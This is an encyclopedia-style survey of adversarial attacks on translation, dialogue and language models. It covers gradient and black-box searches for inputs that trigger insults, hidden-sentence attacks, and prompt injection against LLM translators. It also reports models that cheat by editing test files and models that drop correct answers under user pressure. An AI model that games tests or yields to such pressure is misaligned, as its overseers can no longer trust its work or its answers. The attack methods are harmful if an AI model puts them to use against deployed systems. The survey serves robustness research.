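| Remove a word | Random replacement of 30% of tokens | 53.89% | 64.05% | 19.4% |

Random replacement had a higher success rate than Targeted Flips, largely because an attacker who replaces enough of a sentence will often delete the chosen word. But a dictionary check would be too strict for Ebrahimi and colleagues' attacks, because it would treat "Psy6hothearpeiut" as a deleted word even though a German reader can probably still make it out.

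Wu and colleagues propose new rules for removing a word from a translation. The attacker chooses a word in the source sentence and may change any word except that one. The attack succeeds only if none of the chosen word's dictionary translations appears in the output, because a word can have several translations. For example, Chinese translates "working" differently when it means having a job and when it means functioning. The altered sentence must also be fluent and meaningful.

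Under these rules, their own gradient attack, TWGA, succeeded on 72.91% of the examples against a Transformer, compared with 47.19% for a version of Seq2Sick and 10.60% for random replacement. TWGA uses two language models to keep the text fluent, but human judges rated only 34% of a sample of its sentences as meaningful, 60% as mediocre and 6% as meaningless. Some of the missing words may therefore be reasonable omissions when translating a muddled sentence. A good translation may also use a word that the dictionary lacks. The rules do not cover planted words.

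### Hidden sentences and newer systems

The dispute over validity matters less when an attack removes a whole sentence from the translation, because a correct translation has to include it. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, search for one word to insert between two sentences so that the system translates only the first. In one example, they insert "Although" after a news report about a website failure, and the text continues: "Although the password is 1234, do not share it with anyone." The English still reads naturally, but the French translation stops after the news report.

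The attack counts as successful if the output is within five token edits of the translation of the first sentence alone. Against an English-to-French system, it hid "I planted the bomb" 94% of the time and a longer sentence about a password 58% of the time. The rates for English to German were 71% and 14%. Five edits is a loose limit for a short sentence like "I planted the bomb", but the outputs were nearly identical to the original translations, with average BLEU scores of 95 or more. The search requires the model's gradients, though Sadrizadeh and colleagues give an example that worked on the commercial translator DeepL.

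Gradient search can still find text that current systems translate badly. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) takes gradients from a model that predicts how hard an English text is to translate, so the search needs no access to the translator. Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues rewrote 200 texts this way and had three systems translate them into five languages. xCOMET, a neural network that rates translations from 0 to 1 without a reference translation, gave the originals an average of 0.93 and the rewritten texts 0.82. Scores for Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell by 0.11, nearly as much as the 0.13 drop for the much older NLLB.

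These rewrites have no specific target and do not keep the original meaning. For example, a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." Michel and colleagues' objection does not apply because the rewrites are new test sentences, but unclear English may explain some of the difficulty. People rated the grammar of the rewritten texts at 2.4 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the originals.

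Translators built on general language models have another weakness, which an attacker can exploit without gradients or misspellings. If the source text contains an instruction or a question, the model may respond to it instead of translating it. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text that a model should only process changes what the model does. *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (2024) cites earlier tests in which such systems often answered questions in the source, especially when it was in English. Systems trained only to translate were more robust. In February 2026, Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* reported that Google Translate's Advanced mode sometimes replied to the text, and that switching to Classic mode avoided this.

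## Adversarial learning for dialogue generation

In dialogue research, "adversarial" can also refer to a way of training a system rather than attacking it. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) train a dialogue generator against a second network that learns to distinguish its replies from human ones. They then evaluate the generator with a similar test.

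Jia and Liang cite this work and point out that the two kinds of research share a name but have very different goals. They use their distractor sentences to evaluate an existing system, while adversarial learning uses a second network to improve a generator. The terms are easy to confuse because Li and colleagues call their method "adversarial training", which elsewhere usually means training a model on attack examples.

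### Training against a discriminator

Most dialogue generators of the time learned by likelihood training, which maximizes the probability that a model gives to human replies. Their own replies tended to be dull and repetitive. In an earlier system, Jiwei Li and other colleagues had rewarded replies for being informative, coherent and easy to answer, but no such list covers everything that makes a conversation good. The 2017 method instead follows the Turing test and counts a reply as good if a judge cannot tell it from a human reply.

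The judge is a classifier called the discriminator. Li and colleagues first trained the generator on film subtitles in the usual way and gave the discriminator some practice on its replies. They then repeated these steps:

1. The generator reads a conversation history *x*, consisting of the last two utterances, and samples a reply *y*.
2. The discriminator estimates the probability *Q*₊(*x*, *y*) that a human wrote the reply.
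3. The generator's parameters change so that replies with a high *Q*₊ become more likely.
4. The discriminator trains on new examples of human and generated replies. It gets five updates for each update of the generator.

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which had worked well for images. An image generator can learn directly from the discriminator's gradient, but words cannot change by small amounts, so Li and colleagues instead used a policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning that needs only a reward for each sampled reply:

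$$\nabla J(\theta) \approx \big[\,Q_+(x,y) - b\,\big]\;\nabla \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_{1:t-1})$$

Here *θ* denotes the generator's parameters, *J* is the expected reward and *y*ₜ is the *t*-th word of the reply. The sum is the log probability of the whole reply, so moving the parameters along its gradient makes the reply more likely. The term in brackets scales this step, and its sign determines whether the step makes the reply more or less likely.

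The baseline *b* is the reward that another network predicts for this conversation. If *b* is 0.2, a reply that the discriminator scores at 0.3 becomes more likely, and one it scores at 0.05 becomes less likely. Without a baseline, every update would make the sampled reply more likely, even a poor one, because the discriminator's score is a probability and is never negative. Better replies would still gain more on average, but the updates would be much noisier.

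### Rewards for single words

This formula gives every word in a reply the same reward. For example, the generator might answer "what's your name" with "I don't know", when the human reply was "I am John". The word "I" is a good way to start the reply, so it should get a neutral reward, and only "don't" and "know" should get negative ones. But a single negative reward makes all three words less likely.

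Li and colleagues therefore tried scoring the reply after each word. The discriminator has learned to judge complete replies, so in their first solution the generator completes each partial reply five times, and the average score of the five versions becomes the reward. The average should fall when "don't" follows "I", because the reply can no longer become "I am John".

The completion method is slow, since a 20-word reply needs 100 completions. Training the discriminator on partial replies as well is much faster but makes the discriminator less accurate. The completion method gave better results when there was enough time to run it.

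### Why training needs human replies

When the discriminator's reward was the only signal, training became unstable within a few hours, even though the generator started from a working model. The generator learns only from its own samples. If a few bad updates make its replies worse, the discriminator recognises nearly all of them as machine-generated, and the rewards are uniformly low. The rewards then give no information about what a better reply looks like, and the generator is very unlikely to find one by chance.

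Li and colleagues solved this by also training the generator on human replies, each with a reward of 1. They point out that this is the same as ordinary likelihood training, so the final method alternates between likelihood training and adversarial learning. In another version, the discriminator scores the human replies too, and the generator learns from a reply only if its score is above the baseline.

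### Evaluation by a classifier

To compare systems, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier, the evaluator, to distinguish human dialogues from generated ones. A system's adversarial success is one minus the evaluator's accuracy on new dialogues. This score is 0 if the evaluator is always right and 0.5 if the evaluator does no better than chance.

A bad evaluator would also produce a score of 0.5, so they tested their evaluators on four tasks with known answers. The score should be 0.5 if both sets of dialogues are human or both are generated. It should be 0 if one set is human and the other either consists of random utterances or replaces each human reply with the utterance that came after it. The average error on these tasks was 0.232 for an evaluator that used only single words, 0.193 for a single neural network, and 0.152 for a combined evaluator. They chose the single network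 because it was simpler.

These tasks do not show whether a generator is fooling the evaluator with random-looking text, so Li and colleagues also measured how accurately a classifier could tell generated replies from randomly chosen human ones. High accuracy is good here because a relevant reply should not look like a random one.

| System | Adversarial success | Accuracy against random replies |
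|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training, beam search | 0.037 | 0.942 |
| Likelihood training, most probable word each time | 0.049 | 0.945 |
| Likelihood training, mutual-information reranking | 0.073 | 0.953 |
| Likelihood training, penalty for common replies | 0.090 | 0.880 |
| Likelihood training, random sampling | 0.372 | 0.679 |
| Adversarial learning, one reward per reply | 0.080 | 0.945 |
| Adversarial learning, one reward per word | 0.098 | 0.952 |

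Random sampling had the highest adversarial success, 0.372, but its replies could be told apart from random ones with an accuracy of only 0.679. Asked how long someone had had "this falling sickness", it answered "well everything you did was totally untrue". The adversarial system with a reward for each word answered "A few months, I guess." This system had the highest adversarial success among those whose replies were clearly not random.

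The improvement is small, however. The evaluator still identified the adversarial system's dialogues with about 90% accuracy, and its lead over mutual-information reranking is 0.025, far less than the evaluator's average error of 0.193 on the test tasks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also favours adversarial learning, because its training goal is so close to what the evaluator measures.

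### Human judgements

The human evaluation gives stronger evidence. Crowd workers compared the adversarial system with mutual-information reranking, which generates many candidate replies and favours those that make the original message easiest to guess, thus penalising replies that would fit almost any message. Three judges rated each of 200 items.

| Test | Adversarial system wins | Loses | Ties |
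|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies | 62% | 18% | 20% |
| Simulated conversations of three turns | 72% | 10% | 18% |

Jiwei Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), compares the earlier system with hand-written rewards to the same baseline, mutual-information reranking. The earlier system won 72% of multi-turn comparisons and lost 12%, but on single replies it won only 40% and lost 36%. The main advantage of the learned reward therefore seems to be in single replies.

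The judges were told to prefer replies that were more specific to the conversation, so the test does not measure every aspect of quality. The dissertation's samples show that the adversarial system still gave some dull replies. It answered "I don't think so" both to a remark about someone's eyes being too big for his stomach and to one about a pet snake in the toilet.

Li and colleagues saw no clear improvement in preliminary experiments on machine translation. They suggest that adversarial learning helps most when generated text differs greatly from human text, as in dialogue, where many replies are possible.

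### Text GANs and likelihood training

Liu and Lane (2018), in *Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, applied the method to an assistant that helps people find restaurants. Their discriminator reads a whole conversation and estimates how likely it is that a human agent conducted it successfully. This estimate is the assistant's only reward. The assistant completed more tasks than strong baselines. But as it learned, its conversations could become less like those used to train the discriminator, so Liu and Lane used some feedback from users to correct this.

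Meanwhile, other researchers had produced a series of text GANs and reported that these models wrote better sentences than models trained by maximum likelihood. One motive for using GANs was that they avoid exposure bias. In likelihood training, a model always predicts the next word of a human text, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes.

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) showed that many of these comparisons were misleading because they measured quality and ignored variety. A model that repeats one good sentence would get a perfect score. An ordinary model can also trade variety for quality by using a lower temperature. Word scores are divided by the temperature before they become probabilities, so lowering it makes likely words even more likely.

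One common test used artificial text from a fixed network, so that researchers could calculate how probable each generated sentence was. SeqGAN has the same kind of reward as Li and colleagues' system and also completes partial texts. It scored 8.74, where lower is better, and the best GAN scored 6.91. A model with likelihood training scored 9.40 at the normal temperature of 1, 5.50 at 0.4, and 4.58 at 0.001, although at 0.001 it produced the same text every time.

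Caccia and colleagues therefore compared the quality and variety of the models' output across a range of temperatures. Likelihood training did better than the GANs throughout. On news text, for example, LeakGAN scored 0.27 on BLEU for five-word sequences and 0.51 on similarity between its own sentences, where lower means more varied. Likelihood training at a temperature of 0.8 did better on both, scoring 0.32 and 0.41.

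They also built their own GAN from the best ideas in earlier work and tried 300 configurations, six times as many as for likelihood training. Variety fell sharply as soon as adversarial learning began. The best versions had long likelihood training followed by only small adversarial updates, so they stayed close to the likelihood-trained model that adversarial learning was meant to improve.

These experiments generated free-standing text rather than replies, so they do not directly contradict the human judgements in Li and colleagues' study. But that study did not compare different temperatures, so it is unclear how much of the gain a better-tuned ordinary model could have matched. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) later reduced the gap between GANs and likelihood training. Its model, ScratchGAN, was slightly better at overall consistency but worse at local consistency.

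### The revival in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial learning has since returned as a way to train large language models. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used it to train small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat with access to its text but not its probabilities. The discriminator compares the answers of the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, with those of the student. The student generates eight answers to each prompt, and their average score serves as the baseline.

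This time adversarial learning beat likelihood training on the same teacher answers. GPT-4o scored each model's answers, with 50 meaning as good as its own. On chat prompts, a student with 14 billion parameters scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after likelihood training and 52.1 after adversarial learning, while the teacher scored 51.7. In nearly all comparisons, human judges preferred the adversarially trained students more than half the time.

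Longer answers may explain part of the gain in GPT-4o's ratings. The student's answers averaged 439 tokens after adversarial training, compared with 319 after likelihood training, and the rating instructions mentioned level of detail. Chi and colleagues did not test whether the student's answers became less varied, though in a toy experiment their method concentrated on some of the teacher's outputs and neglected others.

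Training still depends on a delicate balance between the two networks. With a 7-billion-parameter student, skipping the discriminator's initial training lowered the score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the score from likelihood training. When Chi and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student learned to exploit it after about 300 steps by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

Continual updates cause a different problem, which Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, analysed. For a given prompt, the best possible discriminator score is

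$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where *τ* is the teacher's probability for the answer, *q* is its probability among the student answers used for training, and *c* is the same for all answers to the prompt. The reward therefore changes whenever the student does, and the discriminator can forget mistakes that the student has temporarily stopped making. Ma and colleagues took half of the discriminator's examples from earlier versions of the student. This raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over the method of Chi and colleagues, and in one training run the discriminator fell below chance accuracy once instead of six times.

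*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) combined a discriminator with an automatic check of the answer. The reward is the discriminator's probability if the answer passes the check and zero if it fails. On bug fixing, this raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping the edits small, as human programmers do. Training on the check alone also raised accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite whole programs. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but did not raise accuracy.

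The discriminator can also discourage cheating. In an arithmetic task where models could pass by altering the test file, those trained only to pass the test cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for diverging from the original model. Adding the discriminator reduced this to 1%, although a tenth of the example solutions it learned from also cheated. Damani and colleagues say that careful engineering reduced the instability of adversarial learning but did not remove it. When their discriminator read full stories instead of summaries, it relied heavily on length, and the generated stories fluctuated in length.

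The discriminator's score is also a poor measure of quality outside training. *GLARE* (2026), which uses a similar method to forecast social dynamics, warns against treating the score as a calibrated rating of a response, because the score depends on which model supplied the competing answers.

### Telling people from machines today

Classifiers can still recognise much machine-written conversation. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), a BERT classifier distinguished language models' social media replies from human ones with at least 85% accuracy for every model and dataset. That is an adversarial success of at most 0.15, not far above the 0.098 from 2017, though the evaluators and texts differ too much for a direct comparison.

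The result still depends heavily on the evaluator. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave automatic judges pairs of conversations, one between two people and one between a person and an AI, and asked which was which. The detection program GPTZero was right 89.41% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 77.92% and GPT-5.5 75.94%. The AI's adversarial success would therefore be 0.11 with GPTZero as the evaluator and 0.24 with GPT-5.5.

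## Attacks on dialogue generators

A changed reply alone does not show that an attack on a dialogue generator has succeeded. "Try restarting it" and "Which release do you have?" may both be good replies to slightly different versions of a question. Niu and Bansal checked whether replies get worse after an edit that keeps the meaning, and whether they stay much the same after an edit that reverses it. Other researchers choose a reply that no user should receive, such as an insult, and search for an input that produces it. Recent tests often give the conversation a goal that a program can check, such as a completed booking.

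### Edits that should and should not change the reply

Niu and Bansal used model-independent attacks on the Ubuntu technical-support chats. They made five kinds of Should-Not-Change edit to the messages a model has to answer:

- Random swaps exchange neighbouring words, with at most one swap for every four words. "I don't want you to go" becomes "I don't want to you go".
- Stop-word dropout deletes up to eight very common words per turn, but never "not" or a question word.
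- Substituted paraphrases come from a database and replace single words or phrases, such as "bought a bike" with "purchased a bicycle".
- Generated paraphrases come from a neural network that rewrites the whole utterance, so that "How old are you" might become "What's your age".
- Grammar errors reintroduce mistakes that editors had corrected in journal articles, and strip the endings from verbs and plural nouns.

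One kind of Should-Change edit negates the first verb in each utterance. The other replaces a verb, adjective or adverb with its antonym, turning "You need to install Ubuntu" into "You need to uninstall Ubuntu".

They tested two generators, VHRED and Reranking-RL. VHRED encodes each utterance and then the conversation as a whole. Reranking-RL was trained by reinforcement learning to avoid dull replies, with a penalty for any reply that would also be likely after a random message. In the table, activity F1 is the score for technical verbs. The last two columns give the cosine similarity between average word embeddings before and after each edit, for VHRED's inputs and for its replies.

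| Edit | VHRED, activity F1 | Reranking-RL, activity F1 | Similarity of inputs | Similarity of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.94 | 5.67 | | |
| Random swaps | 6.10 | 5.49 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Stop-word dropout | 5.49 | 5.51 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Substituted paraphrases | 5.38 | 5.28 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Generated paraphrases | 4.25 | 4.47 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Grammar errors | 5.60 | 5.33 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
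| Negation | 6.06 | 5.61 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Antonyms | 5.85 | 5.68 | 0.98 | 0.66 |

Generated paraphrases lowered VHRED's score the most, by 28%. Some of this loss may be due to errors in the paraphrasing. Human judges rated the paraphrases 3.26 out of 5 on average, and the paraphrases sometimes left out information that a good reply would need.

VHRED's F1 score was just as high after negation (6.06) as before, which is a failure called over-stability. F1 still compares the model's reply with what a person wrote in answer to the original message. That answer should usually be wrong once the message says the opposite, so a model that took the negation into account would match it less well.

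F1 scores this low are weak evidence on their own. Some old answers would also still be correct, since negating a minor verb may not change what the user wants. The similarity scores strengthen the case, because VHRED's replies changed only about as much after negation as after a few word swaps, and much less than after a paraphrase. The replies seem to depend more on how many words changed than on what the change meant.

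### The CoCoA task

In the CoCoA task, two bots each have a private table and must find the one entry that appears in both. At each turn a bot either writes a message or selects an entry as a guess. The other bot can see the guess, and wrong guesses are allowed. None of the edits that worked on the Ubuntu models affected DynoNet, the best system for this task, so Niu and Bansal tried much cruder ones.

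| Messages between the bots | Completion rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.94 | 16.06 |
| All words random | 0.82 | 22.87 |
| All words random except entities | 0.95 | 17.19 |
| Entities replaced with misleading ones | 0.77 | 24.11 |

Entities are items from the tables, such as the names of schools and companies. When all the non-entity words were randomised, the bots completed the task as often as before. A message denying any link to a company would presumably have the same effect as one offering the company as a clue. Niu and Bansal conclude that the bots use only the entities, but conversations were slightly longer with the randomised words, which suggests that the other words may help a little.

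When their messages were fully random, the bots still found the shared entry 82% of the time, because their guesses reveal so much. A completion rate of 94% is therefore poor evidence that they can hold a conversation.

### Searching for inputs that trigger insults

He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, asked whether a chatbot trained on friendly conversations could still insult or threaten a user. They wrote 200 malicious replies, such as "shut up", and expanded them to 1,000 with variants such as "oh shut up". For each reply, they ran a white-box search for an input that would make the model produce it.

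Their first method treated the input as continuous numbers. It adjusted the vector for each word by gradient until the model produced the target reply under greedy decoding, which always writes the most probable next word. A penalty pushed the vectors towards one-hot form:

$$R(x) = \sum_{t} \Big( \sum_j x_{t,j} \;-\; 2\max_j x_{t,j} \Big)$$

Here *x*ₜ,ⱼ is the entry for word *j* at position *t*, and all entries lie between 0 and 1. The penalty for a position reaches its lowest value, −1, when one entry is 1 and the rest are 0.

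This method found inputs that produced 63.4% of the replies on a list of ordinary ones and 1.7% of those on a list of malicious ones. But the input vectors still did not represent real words. When He and Glass replaced each vector with the word corresponding to its largest entry, the success rate fell to 0% on both lists. An input that had produced "no support for you" now produced "i think you can set". The vectors were very close to one-hot, but the network processes words in order, so the small differences built up from one word to the next.

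Their second method, gibbs-enum, uses real words throughout:

1. Start with a sequence of random words.
2. Choose one position and use the gradient, as HotFlip does, to shortlist the 100 most promising words for it.
3. Run the model with each of the 100 words in that position, and keep the best one if it lowers the loss.
4. Move to the next position. After the last one, start again from the first, and stop when a full sweep brings no improvement.

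The search runs for up to 50 sweeps and repeats from ten random starting points. For an input of 15 words, scoring the candidates in one sweep takes 1,500 runs of the model. Trying the whole vocabulary of 30,000 words at each position would take 450,000 runs.

The loss is the average negative log probability of the target's words *y*₁ to *y*ₘ. When He and Glass wanted natural-looking inputs, they added the same quantity for the input's own words, as measured by a separate language model:

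$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P_{\mathrm{LM}}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})$$

The weight *λ* is 1 for natural-looking inputs and 0 otherwise.

### What counts as a hit

He and Glass call a successful search a hit and define several types:

- For a greedy hit, the model must write exactly the target reply under greedy decoding.
- For an average hit, the words of the target must be at least as probable, on average, as the words of real replies in the test data.
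- For a minimum hit, every word of the target must reach that level. This is stricter, because a long reply full of common words can have a high average even if the insulting part is very improbable.

Average and minimum hits can also require a natural-looking input, meaning that the separate language model assigns it at least the probability of a typical real sentence.

The table gives the results for models with attention, which lets a model draw on every word of the input as it writes each word of the reply. Switchboard contains telephone conversations, and OpenSubtitles contains film dialogue.

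| Training data | Ordinary replies found | Malicious, greedy hit | Malicious, minimum hit with natural input | Malicious, average hit with natural input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 82.8% | 0% | 10.2% | 49.2% |
| Switchboard | 100% | 0% | 0% | 19.6% |
| OpenSubtitles | 100% | 6.6% | 9.8% | 60.8% |

The ordinary replies test how well the search works. For Ubuntu, the model had already given these replies to real messages under greedy decoding, so a trigger input exists for each one. Gibbs-enum found one for 82.8% of them. (For the other two datasets, this column counts minimum hits, because greedy decoding produced too few different replies.) The search finds most triggers but can miss some, so the 0% for malicious replies is strong evidence, but not proof, that the Ubuntu model won't produce them under greedy decoding.

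A minimum hit shows that, word for word, the model gives an insult as high a probability as it gives what people really wrote. The 10.2% doesn't mean that the chatbot insulted anyone. The threshold for the Ubuntu model is a probability of about 2% per word. If every word of a three-word insult and the marker that ends the reply were exactly at that level, the model would produce the insult about once in 6.7 million random samples. Any particular harmless reply is also very improbable, because there are so many possible ones. Minimum hits matter because many chatbots choose words at random according to their probabilities, to avoid repeating the same dull replies.

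The malicious list included "i will kill you" as well as less alarming targets such as "what is your password" and "oh i do not care". The Ubuntu model gave "i will kill you" a high probability after the input "do n't know how to kill, but you might be using it". Ubuntu users often write about killing a process, meaning stopping a program. More than 70% of the Ubuntu targets with minimum hits and natural inputs did not appear in the training data, so the model was not simply repeating abuse from that data. He and Glass argue that training teaches a model what to say but never which responses to avoid.

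The model trained on film dialogue wrote some insults under greedy decoding because its training data contained many, but the published inputs that caused this are gibberish. He and Glass also tested whether the search could make the models produce arbitrary text. They used 500 random sequences of common words as targets and got no hits of any type for any model.

### Searching without gradients

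Most people who want to misuse a chatbot can't see its parameters. In 2016 Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay soon after release because users had provoked racist and sexist replies by trying different inputs. *Say What I Want* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) automated this kind of search as a black-box attack on a chatbot trained on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges.

The Reverse Dialogue Generator is a second network, trained to read a target reply and write a message that should make the chatbot produce it. It learned first from 160,000 pairs of messages and the chatbot's replies, then by reinforcement learning, with a policy gradient like the one used in adversarial learning for dialogue. The reward was the similarity between the chatbot's reply and the target, measured by average word embeddings. Once trained, the generator can be used on new targets without starting again. The strongest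 version of the attack generates 200 messages, sends them all to the chatbot and keeps the one whose reply is closest to the target.

The table gives the average similarity between the chatbot's output and targets that people had written on Twitter. For the first row, the chatbot received the message that the person had been answering when they wrote the target.

| Source of the message | Targets of 1–3 words | 4–6 words | 7–10 words |
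|---|---|---|---|
| Real message | 0.439 | 0.518 | 0.566 |
| Generator before reinforcement learning | 0.446 | 0.529 | 0.559 |
| Generator after reinforcement learning | 0.486 | 0.560 | 0.588 |
| Best of 50 messages | 0.599 | 0.678 | 0.709 |
| Best of 200 messages | 0.621 | 0.694 | 0.726 |

Most of the gain came from trying many messages. Liu and colleagues did not test the generator with 50 attempts but without reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much that training adds.

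They also report success rates of roughly 80% to 100% when a similarity of 0.5 counts as success. That threshold is low, since real messages reach about the same level without any attack. At a threshold of 0.7, the attack succeeded on more than 80% of targets of at least four words, but only for targets that the chatbot had produced earlier. Replies with high similarity can also differ in meaning from the target. For the target "i'm just trying to be a good person", the chatbot's reply began with "i'm not" and still scored 0.952.

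*Chat as Expected* (Liu, Derr and colleagues, 2020), a later study by some of the same researchers, has a clearer measure of success. It searched for short messages that made a Twitter chatbot use a chosen word. The search succeeded for 65% of 200 common words and 30% of 50 malicious or dirty words, although it had a larger budget for the malicious words. The chatbot actually wrote these words, unlike those in most of He and Glass's hits. But a reply with an offensive word isn't necessarily an attack on the user, and in one success the chatbot only swore about some food it was refusing to eat.

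### Rewording messages to current language models

Niu and Bansal's small edits now do limited harm. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tests 41 open models on identifying what a user wanted from a short request. Among the 28 with reasonable accuracy on clean text, swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points. Typing errors did more harm, and their effect varied widely between models. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate model on clean text but lost almost nine times as much accuracy to typing errors as Qwen2.5-7B.

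Rewriting a whole message can still reduce a model's accuracy. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, tested five small open models on questions altered as if someone had typed or dictated them. On school mathematics, where average accuracy was 71.8%, typos from hitting neighbouring keys lowered accuracy by 4.2 points and conversational wording lowered it by 5.7. Condensing the question, as some dictation tools do, caused the largest drop, 26.3 points.

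As with the 2018 paraphrases, part of this loss comes from changes in meaning. Across six sets of tasks, condensing reduced accuracy by a relative 24.1%, but by only 14.9% on the items that an AI judge rated as still the same question. The tests used single questions, so they don't show how errors develop over a conversation.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) also uses a different form of the Should-Change idea. It combines edits that keep the meaning of a reasoning problem with edits that make it unanswerable, where the right response is to refuse or point out the flaw. The stronger models coped well with meaning-preserving surface edits.

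### The same request over several turns

A user can also spread the same information over several messages, in a different order. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two every 15 minutes.

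Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, from Llama 3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Average performance fell from 90% when the models received the full instruction at once to 65% when they received it in pieces, even though a model could try several answers and the simulation stopped at the first correct one. The models' best conversations were only slightly worse than with the full instruction, but the gap between their best and worst grew sharply. Models often guessed the missing details, gave a full answer too early and kept relying on it after new information contradicted it.

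Irrelevant turns make this worse. In *MT-OSC* (2026), which tests six models on the same kind of split instructions, adding one or two turns that changed the subject lowered performance by about 7.9%. Two other kinds of extra turn lowered it by 2.5% to 3%.

### Searching for difficult users

Fixed tests of conversation soon become too easy. One such test, from February 2024, checks whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user wrongly disputes it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* that the test's prewritten challenges no longer worked on Llama 3.1-8B and almost never worked on the newer Qwen3 models. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write the user's messages, rewarding it whenever the target model admitted to a mistake it had not made.

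| Target model | Success of fixed challenges | Success of one learned challenge | Success of two learned challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.0% | 46.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0% | 35.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.4% | 18.3% | 20.6% |

In one conversation, Qwen3-8B correctly named Novak Djokovic as the winner of the 2021 Australian Open and repeated this when the user first objected. After a second, angrier message, it apologised and said Alexander Zverev had won. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) statistically models how long a conversation lasts before the first such inconsistency. It uses 36,951 turns from nine models and reports that a simple monitor could flag most failing conversations several turns in advance.

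Learned messages were not always better than fixed ones. Huang and colleagues also tested whether models forget a preference that the user stated earlier, such as a dietary restriction. On Llama 3.1-8B, the fixed messages caused this failure in 40% of cases, and the best learned version in 22.2%. On Qwen3-32B, the fixed messages caused it in 5.0% of cases, and the best learned version in 16.2%. This test used only 20 conversations.

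*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) extended the search to agents that carry out tasks for customers. In its method, StressSim, one language model plays the customer and another repeatedly rewrites the instructions for the customer's behavior, keeping those that cause the most failures. The customer's goal stays the same. An AI judge rejects conversations in which the customer leaves out necessary information, contradicts earlier statements or stops pursuing the goal.

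The next table shows success rates on retail tasks from τ-bench, where a program checks whether the agent did what the customer wanted. The last column gives the estimated chance that four attempts at the same task would all succeed.

| Agent | Model used to develop the customer | One attempt | Four out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | None (standard customer) | 58.8% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.4 nano | 45.6% | 18.4% |
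| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38.4% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None (standard customer) | 48.0% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.4 nano | 48.8% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.4% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.2% | 11.2% |

The four-out-of-four score exaggerates small differences, since an agent that succeeds in four of five conversations scores only 20% on that task. But success on a single attempt also fell by about a third for both agents when StressSim had developed the customer against them. These customers often held back a detail until later in the conversation, much as Laban and colleagues' simulated users did. Customers developed against other models had little effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a fixed set of difficult customers could easily make an agent look more reliable than it is.

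Sharma and colleagues ran all the agents with low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have prevented some failures. However, their search used only 20 conversations per task and did not always find the worst case. On MultiWOZ, another set of tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a four-out-of-four score of 62.0% against StressSim, but 16.0% against a simpler, hand-designed customer who asks for unavailable services.

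## How adversarial SQuAD was built and what it showed

Jia and Liang attacked reading comprehension systems by adding a distractor sentence to the end of a passage without changing the correct answer. When they presented this work in September 2017, the best system on SQuAD had an F1 score of 84.7, and people scored 91.2. They tested sixteen systems, and every one lost at least 40% of its score when they added the most damaging sentence for each question.

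### SQuAD and the suspicion of keyword matching

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD* from a sample of 536 of the 10,000 most prominent articles in the English Wikipedia. They paid crowd workers to write up to five questions about each paragraph and to highlight the shortest stretch of text that answered each one. They asked for hard questions in the workers' own words and blocked copying from the paragraph. At least two more workers then marked an answer to each development and test question. A system's F1 on a question is its best score against any of the marked answers, ignoring punctuation and articles such as "the".

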